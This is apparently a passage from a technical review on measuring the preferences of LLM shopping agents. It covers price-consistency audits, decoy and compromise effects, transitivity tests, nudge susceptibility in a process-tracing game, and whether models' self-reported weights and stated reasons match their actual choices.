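In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether different questions give the same preferences, using flights, apartments and hotels. They ran the test in July 2026. Each prompt described a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, then asked one of two kinds of question. A pricing question asked for the most the user would pay for an item with no listed price. A comparison question showed two offers with prices and asked how much to raise or lower the second price to make the user indifferent between them.

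To see how the answers should be related, write U(x) for the dollar value of item x to the user. At a listed price of p, the item leaves the user better off by U(x) − p. The highest acceptable price v leaves nothing over:

U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x)

The comparison answer r makes item y, listed at q, exactly as good as item x, listed at p:

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, so r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

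The pricing answers give U(x) and U(y), so a researcher can calculate what r should be and compare it with the model's direct answer. Suppose the model's pricing answers are that the user would pay up to $100 for headphones A and $130 for headphones B. At list prices of $60 and $80, A leaves the user $40 better off and B $50, so B's price could rise by $10 before the two were equally good. If the model's direct answer is $25, the two results differ by $15, or 21% of the average list price. If the direct answer is −$5, it implies that A is the better buy at list prices, while the pricing answers imply that B is.

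The other test uses only comparison questions. If M is a third offer, the step from A to M plus the step from M to B should equal the direct step from A to B, because M's value cancels:

[value of M − value of A] + [value of B − value of M] = value of B − value of A

If the model answers $18 for the step from A to M and $14 for the step from M to B, the path adds up to $32, which is $7 more than the direct answer of $25.

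#### What the models answered

Ford and colleagues wrote three user descriptions for each type of purchase. They asked each model 60 pricing questions and 240 comparison questions, repeating each question 15 times in separate conversations, for 4,500 answers per model. The questions covered 48 pairs of offers, with two paths through a middle offer for each pair.

In the table, two estimates disagree if the 95% confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. A reversal means the answers to the pricing and comparison questions clearly favored opposite offers. The last three columns give the typical error, as a percentage of the average price, after fitting one dollar value per item to all the answers.

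| Model | Path and direct answer disagree | Question types disagree | Question types reverse | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
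| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The fit gives every item its own value and makes no assumption about how attributes combine, so a poor formula for the weights can't explain the errors. For five of the models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of purchase type and user. For Qwen, no set of values fitted in four of the nine.

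Disagreements were common but usually too small to change a purchase. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48 pairs, and five of those were for flights. Qwen had the largest hotel error but few disagreements, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which widened the confidence intervals. So a low count in the table doesn't prove that a model is consistent.

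The hotel errors come from an artificial set of offers. Each offer listed only a rating of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and a price of $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. Few travelers will consider a half-star room at $1,000, so the errors may not be this large in ordinary bookings.

Splitting a change into smaller steps made the path answers less accurate. On four paths where only travel time or floor area changed, GPT-OSS 120B's average error grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 6% to 17%. Small errors in the same direction may be adding up. For example, overstating each of 16 steps by $3 would overstate the total by $48.

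#### If a dollar is not always worth the same

Both tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user at any price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. This assumption lets Ford and colleagues subtract prices from values. If it is false, even a model with perfectly stable weights can fail the tests.

About half of the price-sensitive models in *PriceBench* seemed to respond to percentage differences in price instead of dollar differences. Suppose such a model considers B worth 50% more than A, and would pay up to $150 for B and $100 for A. With A at $60, B is equally good at $90. If B's list price is $80, the comparison answer is 90 − 80 = $10, but the pricing answers imply (150 − 80) − (100 − 60) = $30. If B's list price is $95, the comparison answer is −$5 and the pricing answers imply $15, so the test would record a reversal because the signs differ.

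A budget can have a similar effect. A user who can't spend more than $100 would pay at most $100 for either pair, which hides a preference for B. One of the apartment descriptions mentions staying within a reasonable budget.

Listing A at the highest price the model gave for it would remove much of this ambiguity. The user would then be indifferent between buying A and buying nothing, and should also be indifferent to B at B's own highest price. With A at $100 and B at $80, the comparison answer should be $70 whether the model responds to dollars or to percentages. Hard budgets would still need separate treatment.

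The cause matters less to a designer whose software subtracts prices from stated values, because the purchase will depend on which question the software uses. The audit can't show which answer is closer to what the user wants. It had no human participants and used one wording for each question type, and apparently no one has repeated it on newer models.

It also didn't include forced choices, which the exchange rates from ACES and *PriceBench* are based on. No one appears to have checked whether a model that gives $12 as the most extra that B could cost switches to A when B costs $13 more.

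### Adding an option that should not matter

The list of options can also change the apparent weights. The conditional logit assumes that adding a third product leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. People systematically violate it, and in the best-known case the third product is one that hardly anyone would buy.

Suppose a page adds headphones D, at $90 with 4.4 stars, to A and B. B is cheaper and better rated than D, so nobody should choose D over B. A is cheaper than D but has a lower rating. This makes D a decoy for B, meaning an option that B clearly beats and A doesn't. The table uses the earlier weights of −0.05 per dollar and 4 per star, and the last row is invented.

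| Options and chooser | A | B | D | Odds of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, conditional logit | 35% | 65% | – | 1.8 |
| A, B and D, conditional logit | 28% | 51% | 21% | 1.8 |
| A, B and D, attraction effect | 24% | 74% | 2% | 3.1 |

In the attraction effect, the decoy makes people more likely to choose the product that beats it. In the example, B's share rises from 65% to 74%. A model with fixed weights and random noise can't produce this rise, because in such a model a new product can only take choices away from the others.

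The compromise effect is a preference for the middle option. If the page adds headphones C, at $120 with 4.7 stars, B falls between A and C on both price and rating, and people tend to favor it more strongly over A. C will also take some buyers from B, so the test is whether the odds of choosing B over A rise, not whether B's share does. Either effect would let a seller promote one product by listing another that few people buy.

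Early tests found both effects in language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the classic decoy experiment for language models, using products described by price and quality. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports attraction effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates, and a compromise effect that was stronger in GPT-4. But an initial experiment in which GPT-4 chose between candidates for a mechanical engineering job found no attraction effect. The result can depend on exactly where the decoy lies relative to the other options.

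#### Printers, televisions and phone plans

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on products that no model could have seen in training. They asked 501 people to choose printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. They gave the same choices to 501 "digital twins", copies of GPT-4.1 each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Each person and twin chose once between two products, once from a set that included a decoy, and once from a set that included an extreme option, which made another option a compromise.

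People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither showed the usual compromise effect, and the twins were significantly less likely to choose the compromise option when it was in the middle. People who took longer over their choices did show a compromise effect, so inattention may have hidden it in the rest.

The results don't clearly show that the twins are immune to decoys. The twins already chose the option that the decoy was supposed to help far more often than people did, which left less room for an increase. They may also behave differently from a shopping agent, because they were imitating particular people.

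Results from the same project suggest why new products matter. The twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected, in a famous organ-donation experiment reproduced word for word. In an adapted task about choosing an energy supplier, people showed a large default effect but the twins showed no significant one. Peng and colleagues think the twins were repeating a result from their training data. A model could do the same in a decoy test that copies a textbook example.

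#### The decision model Jev

People who use the probabilities from Jev, the decision model in the product-claim audit, usually assume that an option's probability doesn't depend on the other options listed. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested this assumption in October 2026. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the data. They made 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13, which sorted bank customers' messages, other requests and news stories into categories.

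For each text, the test compared the odds of the right category against the strongest wrong one, with and without a third category. The main analysis used 647 texts for which Jev considered both categories plausible. Every kind of added category shifted the odds. The typical shift in the two main datasets was 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 between repeated runs. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect.

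A category similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, which moved the odds toward the right answer by about 0.10. This is the opposite of an attraction effect.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer tested what happens when the same option appears twice, as when two sellers list the same headphones. A conditional logit treats the paraphrase as a separate option, so the right answer's probability should have fallen from 66% to about 49%. Under elimination by aspects, it should have stayed at 66%, with the two versions of the wrong answer splitting the rest equally. Jev's results didn't match either rule exactly. Its probability for the right answer fell only to 64%, but the paraphrase received about a third of the remainder instead of half.

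Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 categories, the typical shift reached about 1 in log-odds, and filling the list with unrelated categories reduced accuracy from 85% to 81%. Asking a separate yes/no question about each category almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

Adding one category changed Jev's top answer in only 5% to 6% of the banking messages, or 15% if the new category was a paraphrase. So the list of categories affects the probabilities more than the top answer. That is a problem for any weights estimated from those probabilities, including the price-equivalents for Jev. However, the study didn't involve products, and it left decoys and compromises for later work.

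A follow-up, *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), found that independence also failed for both of the models it tested. Answers to two-option questions predicted the probability of the right answer on a longer list with an average error of 9 to 23 percentage points. Weights from two-product choices may therefore predict choices on a full results page poorly. General-purpose models have the same problem. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), removing a rarely chosen answer from a survey question about family lowered the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raised that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%.

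In Buchanan and Foster's test, the third investment changed the odds, but it was worse than both of the others on return and risk. It therefore wasn't a decoy for either one, and the result isn't evidence of an attraction effect.

A shopping version would need two decoys. The researcher would start with two products, A and B, that the model chooses about equally often, then add a decoy for A in some trials and a decoy for B in others, showing the products in every order. If the odds of B over A are higher with B's decoy than with A's, the model has an attraction effect. If both decoys change the odds by the same amount, the model is reacting to the presence of a third product. No one seems to have run this test on a current shopping agent.

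### Cycles when choices are noisy

An agent's choices are transitive if they never form a cycle, such as choosing headphones A over B, B over C and C over A. If they do form a cycle, a trader could in principle charge the agent a small fee for each swap until it had the headphones it started with again.

A single cycle is weak evidence of inconsistent preferences if the choices are noisy. Suppose a chooser ranks A above B above C but follows that ranking in each comparison with only 60% probability. If it makes each of the three comparisons once, the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A chooser that picks at random produces one 25% of the time. Researchers therefore have to test the probabilities of the choices and decide how much variation to allow a consistent chooser.

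*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three standards. P(AB) is the probability of picking A over B.

| Standard | What it allows | Condition for the ranking A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking, followed at least half the time | P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are all at least 0.5 |
| High certainty | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are all at least 0.9 |
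| Mixture | Several rankings, with one drawn for each choice | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is between 0 and 1 |

The mixture condition has to hold for every ordering of the three options, and with more than five options there are further conditions. A chooser can pass the weak standard and fail the mixture standard, or the reverse. A chooser that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, passes the weak standard and fails the mixture standard because its sum is 1.5. A chooser that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often passes the mixture standard. It fails the weak standard because it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which forms a cycle even though each ranking is transitive. A shopping agent that uses a different ranking for each wording of a request could produce this pattern when a researcher pools the results.

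#### Investments

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity in June 2026 with the same twelve models and the same investments as in their other tests. They averaged over both orders of each pair and then applied the weak standard. If a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. A random chooser would pass half the time.

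GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B passed every time. Seven others passed at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 85.7% of the time. Some of Haiku's failures may be sampling error, because the researchers could not read its logits and relied on 25 answers per pair. A model that truly favors one investment 55% of the time will pick the other more often in about 31% of samples of that size.

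Every model also favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. But the results cover only one-word answers about two numerical attributes. They also don't rule out the lexicographic semiorder, which produces cycles only when neighboring options differ by less than the threshold. A test for shopping agents would need products such as A, B and C, with ratings close enough that the agent ignores the difference between neighboring products but not the difference between A and C.

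#### Moral principles

The November 2026 study by Wasson and colleagues gave much less orderly results. From January to April 2026, they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations from seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Pairing each category with every other gives 21 pairs. The researchers repeated this set of pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for 12 sets per model.

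Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weak standard, 13 the mixture standard and 8 the high-certainty standard. GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets met the weak standard and 6 met the high-certainty standard. Reversing the order of the violations changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases.

Most of this did not show up in the averages. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weak and mixture standards, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash met the mixture standard on its averages but not in any individual set.

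These results are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent's preferences form cycles. A moral violation in a one-sentence story has no price or rating, and the stories within a set also differed in severity. The scoring was also stricter than Buchanan and Foster's, who corrected for position and then scored triples one at a time. Here, a set of seven options contains 35 triples, and a cycle in any one of them fails the whole set. If each triple passed 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of sets would pass, which is close to the 60% that met the weak standard.

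The warning about averaging applies to shopping. A researcher who pools choices of headphones and washing machines across five wordings of the request may find a clear ranking of attributes that the agent never used for any one product or wording. Researchers should run the test on each set of choices before pooling them.

### Choices from a budget

Cycles can also appear when a chooser decides how much of each good to buy, and economists check for them with revealed-preference tests. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, the shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. Each time, the shopper turns down the other basket even though it would have cost only $8. No fixed preferences can explain both choices if more coffee and tea is always better.

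This kind of test doesn't require a formula for the weights. But it can detect inconsistency only if prices vary enough that the shopper could have afforded each basket when choosing the other.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used budgets like these to test GPT-3.5 Turbo on decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money. Its choices were more consistent than those of people in a parallel experiment, though its consistency scores depended on how the researchers worded the task. This was an early sign that a language model could behave like the consumer in an economics textbook, but OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

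A model can pass such a test without making any judgment about coffee or tea. If it always spends half the money on each, it will pass at any prices, even when the user dislikes tea.

### Consistent preferences can belong to someone else

An agent can pass every test in this section and still choose badly for most people. For example, one that always buys the most expensive headphones has a transitive ranking, and adding cheaper products to the page will never change its choice.

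Buchanan and Foster demonstrate this more clearly with real models. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on investment choices, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to avoid it. On new investments, both copies showed almost exactly the intended attitude. Both always preferred an investment that was better on both return and risk, and their transitivity scores were 1.00 and 0.96.

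Yet the two copies would give different advice. One investment might have an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another 12% with 40%. According to the formula the researchers used for training, the copy that is almost indifferent to risk should prefer the 12% investment and the cautious copy the 10% one. The first copy would serve a cautious investor badly, and nobody could detect the problem from its high consistency scores.

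Ford and colleagues also point out that a model could answer all 300 questions in their own audit consistently and still assign values that the user would reject. To check for this, they suggest putting the same pricing and comparison questions to the people who wrote the descriptions of what they want.

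## Checking choices against what the agent looks up and what it reports

All the methods so far infer weights from an agent's answers. Researchers can check those weights against a log of what the agent looked up before it chose, and against the agent's own account of how heavily it weighed each attribute.

### What the search reveals

In process tracing, a researcher hides the attribute values, lets the chooser open them one at a time, and records which ones it opens, in what order, and when it stops. Payne and colleagues did this with boxes that opened under a mouse pointer. For a language model, the researcher can put each value behind a tool call (a request that the model sends to other software) and log the calls. Opening a value usually carries some penalty for the chooser. Without one, a chooser could open the whole table whatever rule it used, and the researcher would learn little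 from the log.

Different rules require the agent to look up different values. The table applies five rules from the first section to the same three pairs of headphones, with the same cutoffs, using the lenient ones for satisficing. The prices, ratings and battery lives of the three pairs make nine hidden values.

| Rule | Values opened | Order | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 9 | One product at a time | B |
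| Elimination by aspects | 5 | Three ratings, then the prices of B and C | B |
| Tallying | 9 | One attribute at a time | A |
| Satisficing | 3 | Everything about A | A |
| Rating first | 3 | The three ratings | C |

A weighted sum and elimination by aspects both lead to B, so the choice can't tell them apart, but one needs nine values and the other only five. A common index summarizes the order of search:

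index = (p − a) / (p + a)

Here p is the number of moves to another attribute of the same product, and a is the number of moves to the same attribute of another product. The index is +1 for the weighted sum in the table and −1 for the rating-first rule.

The order in which a chooser opens values is weaker evidence than which values it opens, because a weighted sum can also be computed one attribute at a time, by adding up the differences between products. When each lookup carries a charge, though, even a chooser that weighs everything may skip an attribute that is unlikely to change its decision. Varying the charge helps distinguish the two strategies. As the charge falls, a chooser using a weighted sum should open more values, while a strict rating-first chooser has no use for product prices unless ratings tie.

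### A game with hidden prizes

The largest process-tracing study of language models is by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*. They adapted a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people in 2023, and used the people's results for comparison. The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. Each cell hides the number of prizes of that type in that basket, from 0 to 10. The player can open cells, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The score is

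score = (points per prize × number of prizes, added over all types) − cost of the cells opened

The game gives the player the weights by stating what each prize is worth, so it tests how a model gathers and uses information, not what the model values. In one example, the five types of prize are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. An extra 17-point prize adds far more to a basket than an extra 1-point prize, which is worth less than the points deducted for opening a cell. The five values always add up to 30, and a basket picked blindly is worth 150 points on average. The best strategy nets about 184.

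Fourteen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the game as text. Each model played 300 to 340 games under each of three prompts for each kind of nudge (a change in how the game presents the options). One prompt contained only the instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added twelve games that people had played.

#### Too little search and too much

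In games without a nudge, people opened a limited number of cells, and in the version used to test defaults they earned 161 points on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely opened anything and earned 146, about what a blind pick would bring. GPT-4o Mini often opened entire rows or columns and earned 143, so it lost more points by opening cells than it gained from the information. Opening all 25 cells of the largest table uses up 50 points, while even the best strategy nets only about 34 more than a blind pick. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favored the leftmost columns or the diagonals, though a cell's position is unrelated to the value of the prizes.

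Cherep, Maes and Singh compared the models' search with people's by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of cells opened. The gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It was significant in nearly all comparisons, mostly between 0.27 and 0.98. Several models still earned about as much as people, including GPT-4o with 163 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 164. Only GPT-5, with 167, earned significantly more.

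#### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

The researchers then added the nudges. In default games, the player could accept or decline one basket before opening any cells. In suggestion games, the game recommended a random basket and opened its largest number for free, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. In highlighting games, the game deducted 1 point for opening a cell in one random row and 3 points for opening any other cell.

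| Measure | People | Models that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | Seven models, 94–100% |
| Chose a basket suggested early | 35% | Eight models, all higher |
| Chose a basket suggested late | 25% | Many at 42–77%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13%, o3 Mini at 7% |
| Opened the highlighted row first when another prize was worth more | 57% | Eight models, 83–100% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time. This was profitable because the default was usually a good basket and accepting it saved the cost of searching. It was the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of how many points each was worth. When offered a default, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, compared with 175 for people. A researcher who looked only at earnings would have concluded that the models played like people.

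The final choice can also fail to show how the agent reached it. In the study's first version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start of the game unless its prompt contained human examples. Yet it ended up with the default basket about as often as people did.

Accepting a suggestion can be the right choice, because the free cell shows how many of one prize the suggested basket holds. Suppose the prizes are worth 19 and 11 points and the free cell shows eight of the 19-point prize. That basket is worth roughly 8 × 19 + 5 × 11 = 207, well above the 150 expected from an unopened basket. If the free cell instead shows eight of a 1-point prize, the basket is worth only about 153. A good player would accept the first kind of suggestion far more often than the second. Most models earned 137 to 166 points in these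 games, while people earned 171 to 174, which suggests that the models were less selective. But many models also trailed people in games without suggestions, so poor search explains part of the gap.

The highlighting result needs a similar qualification, because starting with the highlighted row can be reasonable even when its prize isn't worth the most. If the highlighted prize is worth 13 points and another is worth 16, opening the highlighted row across five baskets uses 5 points instead of 15. Cherep, Maes and Singh treat the highlighted row as the best place to start only if its prize is worth the most. How much a player adjusts to the prize values is better evidence. People started with the highlighted row 94% of the time when its prize was the most valuable and 57% of the time when it wasn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro started there every time when the prize wasn't the most valuable. Claude 3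 Haiku started there in only 1% of games even when the row took the fewest points to open and had the most valuable prize.

A fourth nudge tested whether models could use better information. The game opened six cells for free. In the first version it chose them at random, in the second partly by how extreme their numbers were, and in the third partly with a model of human search that picks the most useful cells. People's earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points across the three versions, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini earned between 130 and 138 points in all three.

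#### What reasoning changed

At their usual settings, the reasoning models o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or highlighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only on highlighting. But these results depended on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults. At medium effort, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted fewer defaults than people did. More reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to start with a highlighted row of lower value, but it had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

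The improvement was expensive. In default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. A company that limits its shopping agent's reasoning to save money may therefore get an agent that is easily steered by defaults.

All fourteen models have successors, and no one appears to have repeated the game on those successors. A later test of agents that operate a graphical interface, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), found a smaller benefit from reasoning. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time. Preselecting it raised the figure to 92% without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning. But reasoning made agents more susceptible to nudges that relied on social influence.

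### Asking a model for its weights

An easier check is to ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, but it is hard to tell self-knowledge from a good guess. A model's report that it weighs price heavily when buying headphones may only reflect what most shoppers care about, and could be right by luck.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each chooser, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used the weighted sum of the attributes to determine 50 choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on all 5,000 choices, without including the weights in the training data.

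Next, the researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser and estimated the models' weights from these choices by logistic regression. These learned weights closely matched the random ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o Mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice. The researchers averaged ten reports per chooser, and these averages correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini.

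Common sense can't explain these correlations, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the fine-tuning, the original models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their own choices, since no conversation contained both choices and reports.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. Fifty choices give somewhat noisy estimates, so the true agreement is probably higher, but a single reported weight could still be far off.

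Training improved the reports. After Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half the choosers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new choosers for whom the models had learned no special preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o Mini. The best published figure for people is about 0.80.

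The figures of 0.46 and 0.40 are the most relevant to an ordinary shopping agent, which uses its default weights and has not been trained to report them. They are also the hardest to interpret, because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports.

The prompt has to state the range of each attribute, because weights on this scale apply to the whole range. Without the ranges, even an accurate report doesn't give an exchange rate. Suppose a model reports −60 for price and 40 for rating. If prices run from $50 to $150 and ratings from 3 to 5 stars, a dollar is worth 0.6 points and a star 20, so the exchange rate is about $33 per star. If the model instead assumed prices from $50 to $100, the same weights imply about $17 per star.

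### Does the model consult a stored fact?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but argues that it doesn't establish introspection. For that, a report must depend on something inside the model that the prompt doesn't reveal, and the model must produce the report by representing its own processing, not just by doing the task. Random weights largely satisfy the first condition, but whether the second is met remains open, as Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings," which the model retrieves when asked. The report would then be accurate without introspection.

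An agent's stored description of how it chooses could differ from the process behind its choices, which matters for measurement. If a later update changed that process but not the description, the agent would keep reporting its old weights.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tested whether a model's choices and its reports about them share a source. The researchers repeated the random-weights experiment on open models, whose internals they could inspect, by training small sets of added parameters. Every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters eventually learned to choose by the intended weights, which had correlations of about 0.9 with the weights behind its choices. Only the largest began to report the new weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with the weights behind their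 choices, which the researchers could not explain.

In a more carefully tuned run of the largest model, accurate reports came long after good choices.

| Training step | Intended weights and weights behind choices | Weights behind choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model never trained on reports, so learning to choose does not automatically make its self-description accurate. The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor.

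The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same chooser's preferences and chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behavior returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same amount.

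These results are evidence against the idea that a model stores its self-description separately from whatever drives its choices. They don't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because the model could use one stored fact about Macbeth's tastes both to choose and to report, without monitoring anything. A shared source is reassuring for someone measuring weights whether or not the model monitors itself, since a change to that source should alter both the choices and the report. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues also studied only preferences they had trained into the models as weighted sums of five attributes.

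### When a model names its main reason

Shopping agents more often give a reason, such as "I chose these for the battery life," than a list of weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni, June 2026) compares such reasons with a statistical model of the same agent's choices. It tests GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning.

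The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software tools. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. After each choice, the model named one attribute as the most important. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to 400 problems per topic and tested it on 100 others, with four layouts and three samples of each.

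To find what drove a choice, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose the weights per level are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.7 for durability and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, while Drug B is two levels better on safety and one level better on durability. A's advantages add up to 2.0 and B's to 2.7, so the formula predicts B. Safety is the main driver because it contributes 2.0 of B's 2.7 points, even though efficacy has the largest weight. A model that names safety as the main driver is right about this choice, but reading its answer as a ranking of weights would wrongly place safety above efficacy.

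The table compares the fitted weights with two simpler rules, equal weighting and tallying (counting advantages). The last column shows how often the attribute the model named was the main driver according to the fitted weights.

| Topic | Choices predicted by fitted weights | By equal weighting | By counting advantages | Named attribute was the main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 62.4% | 57.4% |
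| Policies | 83.2% | 68.6% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 63.9% | 55.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 69.2% | 63.4% | 61.0% |

Fitted weights predicted the models' choices more accurately than equal weights, by 11 percentage points, so the models gave some attributes more weight than others. Their stated reasons were less informative. In the software problems with little reasoning, the fitted weights predicted 86.5% of GPT-5-nano's choices, but the attribute it named was the one that influenced the choice most only 36.8% of the time.

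The overall 61% is also less impressive than it looks. An option often wins on only one or two of the four attributes, so there are few plausible reasons to choose it. If the three levels were equally common, a model that randomly named one of the attributes favoring its choice would match the main driver slightly more than half the time.

Some mismatches are harmless, because two attributes may contribute almost equally. When the gap between the two largest contributions was in the bottom quarter, the named attribute differed from the one that contributed most in 42% of cases, compared with 11% when the gap was in the top quarter. When an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging replaced durability, the models gave it as their reason in at most 0.3% of cases.

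More reasoning improved the match in all three topics for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B, but worsened it for Ministral-3-14B. Asking for scores instead of a single reason didn't help. In a fresh conversation, the same models rated how decisive each difference was, and the top-rated attribute was the main driver 61.3% of the time.

#### Removing the attribute

The fitted weights could be wrong too, so Freedman and Toni tested them on one model in each topic. They either removed an attribute from both options or set it to medium for both, then checked whether the choice changed. Doing this to the attribute with the largest fitted weight changed 46% of Qwen3-14B's policy choices and 38% of Ministral-3-14B's software choices, more than doing it to any other attribute.

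The most useful cases are the 314 in which the model named one attribute and the fitted weights pointed to another.

| Change to the options | Choices that changed when applied to the fitted driver | When applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the statistical model and the agent's stated reasons disagreed, the statistical model better predicted what would change the choice. The attribute the agent named still mattered in about a third of cases, so the stated reasons were often incomplete rather than invented.

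### Combining the evidence

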